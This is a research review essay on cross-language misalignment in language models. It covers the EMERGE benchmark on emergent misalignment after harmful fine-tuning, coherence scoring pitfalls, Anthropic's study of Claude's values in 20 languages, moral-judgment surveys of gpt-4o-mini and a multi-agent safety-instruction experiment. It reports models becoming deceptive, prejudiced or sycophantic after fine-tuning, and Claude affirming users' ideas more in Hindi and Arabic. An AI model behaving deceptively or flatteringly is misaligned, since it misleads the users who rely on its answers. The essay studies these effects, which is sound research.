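In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measure eight harmful behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice, whereas evaluations usually combine them into one rate. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. Their measure of change is the share of previously acceptable answers that fine-tuning has in effect made unacceptable. Like Ivanova's formula for lost refusals, it allows for different starting rates. If the rate of unacceptable answers rises from 2% to 22% in English and from 20% to 36% in Yoruba, the change is about 0.20 in both, although English has the larger increase in percentage points.

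Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. It was near zero in control models trained on harmless answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the effect is real in susceptible models. The change showed no clear relationship with model size.

The usual single misalignment rate tracked the overall change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but often did not show which behaviours had changed. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight usual questions, yet their change in discrimination was 0.18. So if English training produced the same misalignment rate in Turkish and Hindi, it could still have made the model more deceptive in one language and more prejudiced in the other.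 Similarly, a rate of zero in Hausa would not rule out transfer.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment carried over more evenly between topics than between tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring was more misaligned as a tutor in other subjects than a model trained on harmful critiques was. Comparisons between languages should therefore keep the task the same, and a loose translation of the questions might change it.

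The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B also limits what anyone can infer from Tiny Aya about newer models. Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no misalignment in English, so it could not be used to test whether misalignment would spread to other languages. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning method had little effect because of the model's unusual architecture, in which the adapters changed attention in only 16 of 64 layers.

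### When poor fluency looks harmful or safe

Fine-tuning made answers less coherent in all eight EMERGE models, and in Qwen3-8B the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. The loss could be worse in languages that a model already writes poorly. In that case, whether misalignment seems to have spread can depend on how researchers count incoherent answers.

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 100 answers in each of two languages. In English, 95 are coherent and 19 of those are malicious. In Yoruba, only 40 are coherent and 8 of those are malicious.

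| What counts as unsafe | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers, as a share of all answers | 19% | 8% |
| Malicious answers, as a share of coherent answers | 20% | 20% |
| Malicious or incoherent answers, as a share of all answers | 24% | 68% |

The same answers could support the conclusion that Yoruba is safer than English, equally safe or much less safe.

Qwen3-0.6B is probably a real case of false safety. After Hindi training, it complied with only 4.8% of harmful Hindi requests, but it also became less willing or able to answer harmless ones. Hawkins and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of collapse. When they trained models for longer, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because the models could no longer answer properly. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which invalid answers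 in low-resource languages were counted as successful attacks.

Studies of emergent misalignment usually score coherence separately and exclude incoherent answers. This is the fairest of the three methods, but the remaining answers may not be representative, for example if the model writes coherent Yoruba only in reply to simple questions. The scoring instructions can also favour English. The instructions Rao and colleagues used for their English test reserve the lowest coherence score for text that is "not even valid English", so a judge that followed them literally would discard coherent Yoruba answers.

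*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya did worse than other models of up to 9 billion parameters in languages with small or moderate amounts of text, which matters for interpreting its results in Hausa and Yoruba. Weak transfer to Hausa could mean that the harmful persona is less active in that language or that the model cannot express it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to report malicious, harmless and incoherent answers separately for each language, and have native speakers check a sample.

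## Why one model expresses different values in different languages

A model can share much of its internal processing across languages and still behave differently in each. These differences affect refusals and harmful advice, and also everyday behaviour, such as how warmly the model responds to a business plan or how readily it points out a mistake.

### Claude's values in 20 languages

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, identified 3,307 values in real conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They define a value as a normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates, such as honesty or encouragement. This definition applies to the responses, whether or not Claude itself holds values.

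In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* used this list to compare languages:

1. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones by hand.
2. They sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and on the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.
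3. A Claude model labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that the researchers could control for them.
4. The researchers looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised the patterns as four axes.

Methods of this kind typically give each value a positive or negative weight on an axis. For example, encouragement might have a weight of 3 on the warmth–rigour axis, positivity 2 and accuracy −4. A response that expresses all three would have a position of 1, the sum of the weights, which is slightly towards warmth. A response near the middle may therefore express both warmth and rigour, or neither.

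| Axis | What it contrasts | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | accommodating the user, or guarding against harm | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–rigour | positivity and care, or accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
| Candour–execution | admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished, confident answer | Dutch; Indonesian |

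The values Claude expressed differed most between languages on warmth–rigour and candour–execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic notes that a business plan could therefore seem better or worse to a user depending on whether they asked Claude about it in Hindi or Russian.

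#### How large and reliable the differences are

For scale, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. A gap of this size matters over many conversations but is little help in predicting any single answer.

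With about 15,500 conversations per language, even a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between languages would be statistically reliable, so the fact that Claude is warmest in Hindi does not by itself show that a user would notice the difference.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. Claude's responses could therefore differ between languages in many ways that the axes don't measure. The controls also cannot remove every difference between users. If Hindi speakers who ask about business plans are more often students and Russian speakers more often managers, Claude may be responding to that difference rather than to the language.

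Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, which is another possible source of error. If the model labels an ordinary polite form in Hindi as warmth, part of the difference between languages comes from the labelling. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining bias.

Anthropic does not know which properties of the training data cause the differences, or how much of the variation is desirable. Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to express, does not specify how those values should vary between languages. Anthropic also does not know what variation users want. For example, Hindi speakers might welcome a warmer tone but still want Claude to tell them that their business plan has a serious flaw.

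### Moral judgments that do not match the speakers

A model may adopt the outlook of the people who write in each language. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tests this idea for moral judgments, using 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Respondents rate actions such as cheating on taxes, divorce and political violence from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

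The researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini each question ten times in each survey language and averaged the answers. For each country, they then weighted these averages by each language's share of the survey questionnaires. Switzerland's score, for example, is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

The model's answers varied between languages, but not in the way the populations' answers did. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. The pattern also depended on the subject:

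- The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and similar acts almost equally in every language, and more strongly than most populations do.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries.
- On political violence, its answers varied more than public opinion does and were generally more permissive.

At one point the paper describes the model as more restrictive than non-Western populations on the personal issues in the middle group. The model was probably more permissive than those populations, because the description conflicts with how the paper calculates the gap and with its finding that the answers cluster around the more accepting Western range.

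Vicario and colleagues also found that Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. Their method produces some of this convergence because the model is given only the language of the question, so it cannot reproduce differences between countries that share a language. Surveyors used English for 86% of the questionnaires in Kenya and 55% in Nigeria, so these countries' model scores depend heavily on the same English answers as Britain's. Egypt, Iraq and Morocco all receive the same Arabic score.

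Asking the same questions in every language avoids the differences between users that Anthropic could only adjust for statistically. However, a rating from 1 to 10 is weak evidence of how a model gives advice, and gpt-4o-mini is a small model from the GPT-4 generation. The results show that a model's answers in a language need not represent its speakers' moral views. Claude's warmth in Hindi could still reflect how Hindi speakers talk, because a model could learn how people talk in a language without learning their opinions.

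### Safety instructions in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) claims, based on simulated groups of AI agents, that the same safety instructions can improve behaviour in one language and worsen it in another. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, takes the title from the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

In each run, ten agents played residents of a closed facility for 15 turns. Events put them under growing pressure to take part in sexual coercion, punish one another and expel a resident into freezing weather. Fukui varied how many agents received about 200 tokens of extra instructions to refuse harmful acts and resist group pressure. The characters and events were written in the language of the run, but the instructions were always in English. Every run in the 16-language experiment used Llama 3.3 70B.

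Fukui scored each run with a "collective pathology index":

index = z(monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z shows how far the amount of that kind of speech is from the average, in standard deviations. A program identified sexual and protective speech by keywords, and private monologue by parentheses or asterisks. In an initial experiment with 150 runs, the average index in English fell from 1.27 when no agents had the instructions to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. In the first stage of the larger experiment, the index rose in eight languages, including Dutch, French and Chinese, and fell in the other eight.

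#### What the index measures

The parts of the index show a different pattern from the total. The table shows the average change when all ten agents had the instructions.

| Part of the index | Eight languages where the index rose | Eight languages where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Monologue | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual content | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Protective speech | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Whole index | +0.19 | −0.53 |

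In both groups, sexual content decreased and protective speech increased on average. The index rose in eight languages only because the agents wrote more private thoughts. Fukui interprets these thoughts as withdrawal from the group, but an agent that privately notes that something is wrong has at least recognised the problem. In the initial experiment, when the scenario required forced intimacy, 74% of the instructed agents refused in Japanese, compared with 37% in English. Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals were less useful because they appealed to the group instead of confronting specific acts.

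Keyword counts are also easily skewed in comparisons across languages. Fukui measured the ratio of group words to individual words in agents' output. In GPT-4o-mini's Japanese output, the ratio rose from 1.4 to 1,555 once Fukui stopped counting the *-san* in *mina-san* ("everyone") as a reference to an individual.

#### How strong the reversal is

Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index had risen or fallen, which guaranteed that the two groups would separate completely. Across all 1,174 runs, the instructions significantly lowered the index in one group and had no significant effect in the other. This suggests that the instructions worked less well in some languages, but not that they generally backfired.

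The changes Fukui lists for individual languages also do not match the averages in the same table. Fukui lists a rise of 1.87 for Dutch, but the average rises by only 0.19, from −0.001 to 0.192. For English, the listed fall is 2.49, but the average falls by 1.03.

The Japanese result did not extend to the other models either. In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, the index fell slightly in Japanese, though not significantly. It fell in English in all three models, but the fall in Qwen was not significant. Fukui acknowledges that the Japanese result may have occurred because Llama had difficulty applying English instructions to a Japanese conversation. The experiments did not test the same safety instructions written in Japanese.

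### Weighing the explanations

Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. This would fit the weaker refusals in low-resource languages and Claude's behaviour in English, where it showed the most caution and depth and ranked among the highest for rigour. Opus 4.7 differed from Sonnet 4.6 in the same directions, so its character training may have had the most effect in English. But weak transfer from English does not easily explain why Claude was most candid in Dutch. In Fukui's experiment, dividing the 16 languages by their amount of web text put only 10 in the expected group, when chance would give about eight.

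A model might learn an exacting tone in a language where much of its training text is professional writing, and a friendlier tone in one where much of it is casual conversation. Anthropic suggests that professional writing may be overrepresented in some languages, but has not tested whether this affects Claude's values.

**Conversational norms.** A model may also learn how speakers of a language usually address one another. In Fukui's first experiment, about 89% of protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. The Japanese share was the same with and without the safety instructions, so the instructions did not cause it. This is some evidence for learned norms, although the classification again relied on keywords, such as the Japanese for "together". Broad cultural categories predicted the index poorly, since it rose in Dutch, Italian and French, which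 Fukui had chosen partly to represent individualist countries.

Either the language itself or the way users write in it could trigger differences in the values a model expresses during a conversation. Training can tie a behaviour to the part of a hidden state that represents language, so a model might become warmer whenever it detects Hindi. Alternatively, Hindi requests might contain more polite forms, which activate politeness features that all languages share. An equally polite English request would then receive an equally warm answer. Anthropic's control for the user's values makes the second explanation less likely, but could miss differences in grammar and tone.

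### How to tell the explanations apart

Anthropic could start with the conversations it has already labelled. If character training carries over poorly to languages with less data, the change in expressed values from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 should be larger in English than in those languages. If the differences between languages come mainly from pretraining text, and the two models had similar pretraining, the change should be about the same in every language.

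A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could take one pretrained model and proceed as follows:

1. They train several copies further on Hindi text, varying the amount, the genre or the manner in which people address each other, one at a time.
2. They give every copy the same training in values, mostly in English.
3. Before and after this training, they give each copy matched requests in English and Hindi. Native speakers write a polite and a blunt version of each request.
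4. They add a Hindi language direction to the hidden states while the model processes an English request, and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size.
5. Bilingual people rate the answers, without knowing which copy produced them.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | The gap between Hindi and English appears mainly after the training in values, and is smaller in copies that read more Hindi |
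| Genre | The gap exists before the training in values and changes with the genre, even when the manner of address stays the same |
| Conversational norms | The gap changes with the manner of address within a single genre |
| Language feature | The Hindi direction makes answers warmer although the request has not changed |

More than one of these results could occur, because a model might learn a norm from Hindi conversations and then apply it whenever the language feature is active. The Hindi direction would probably also change the answer's language, so the raters would need to judge politeness separately from substance, for example by checking whether each answer identifies the same flaw in a business plan.
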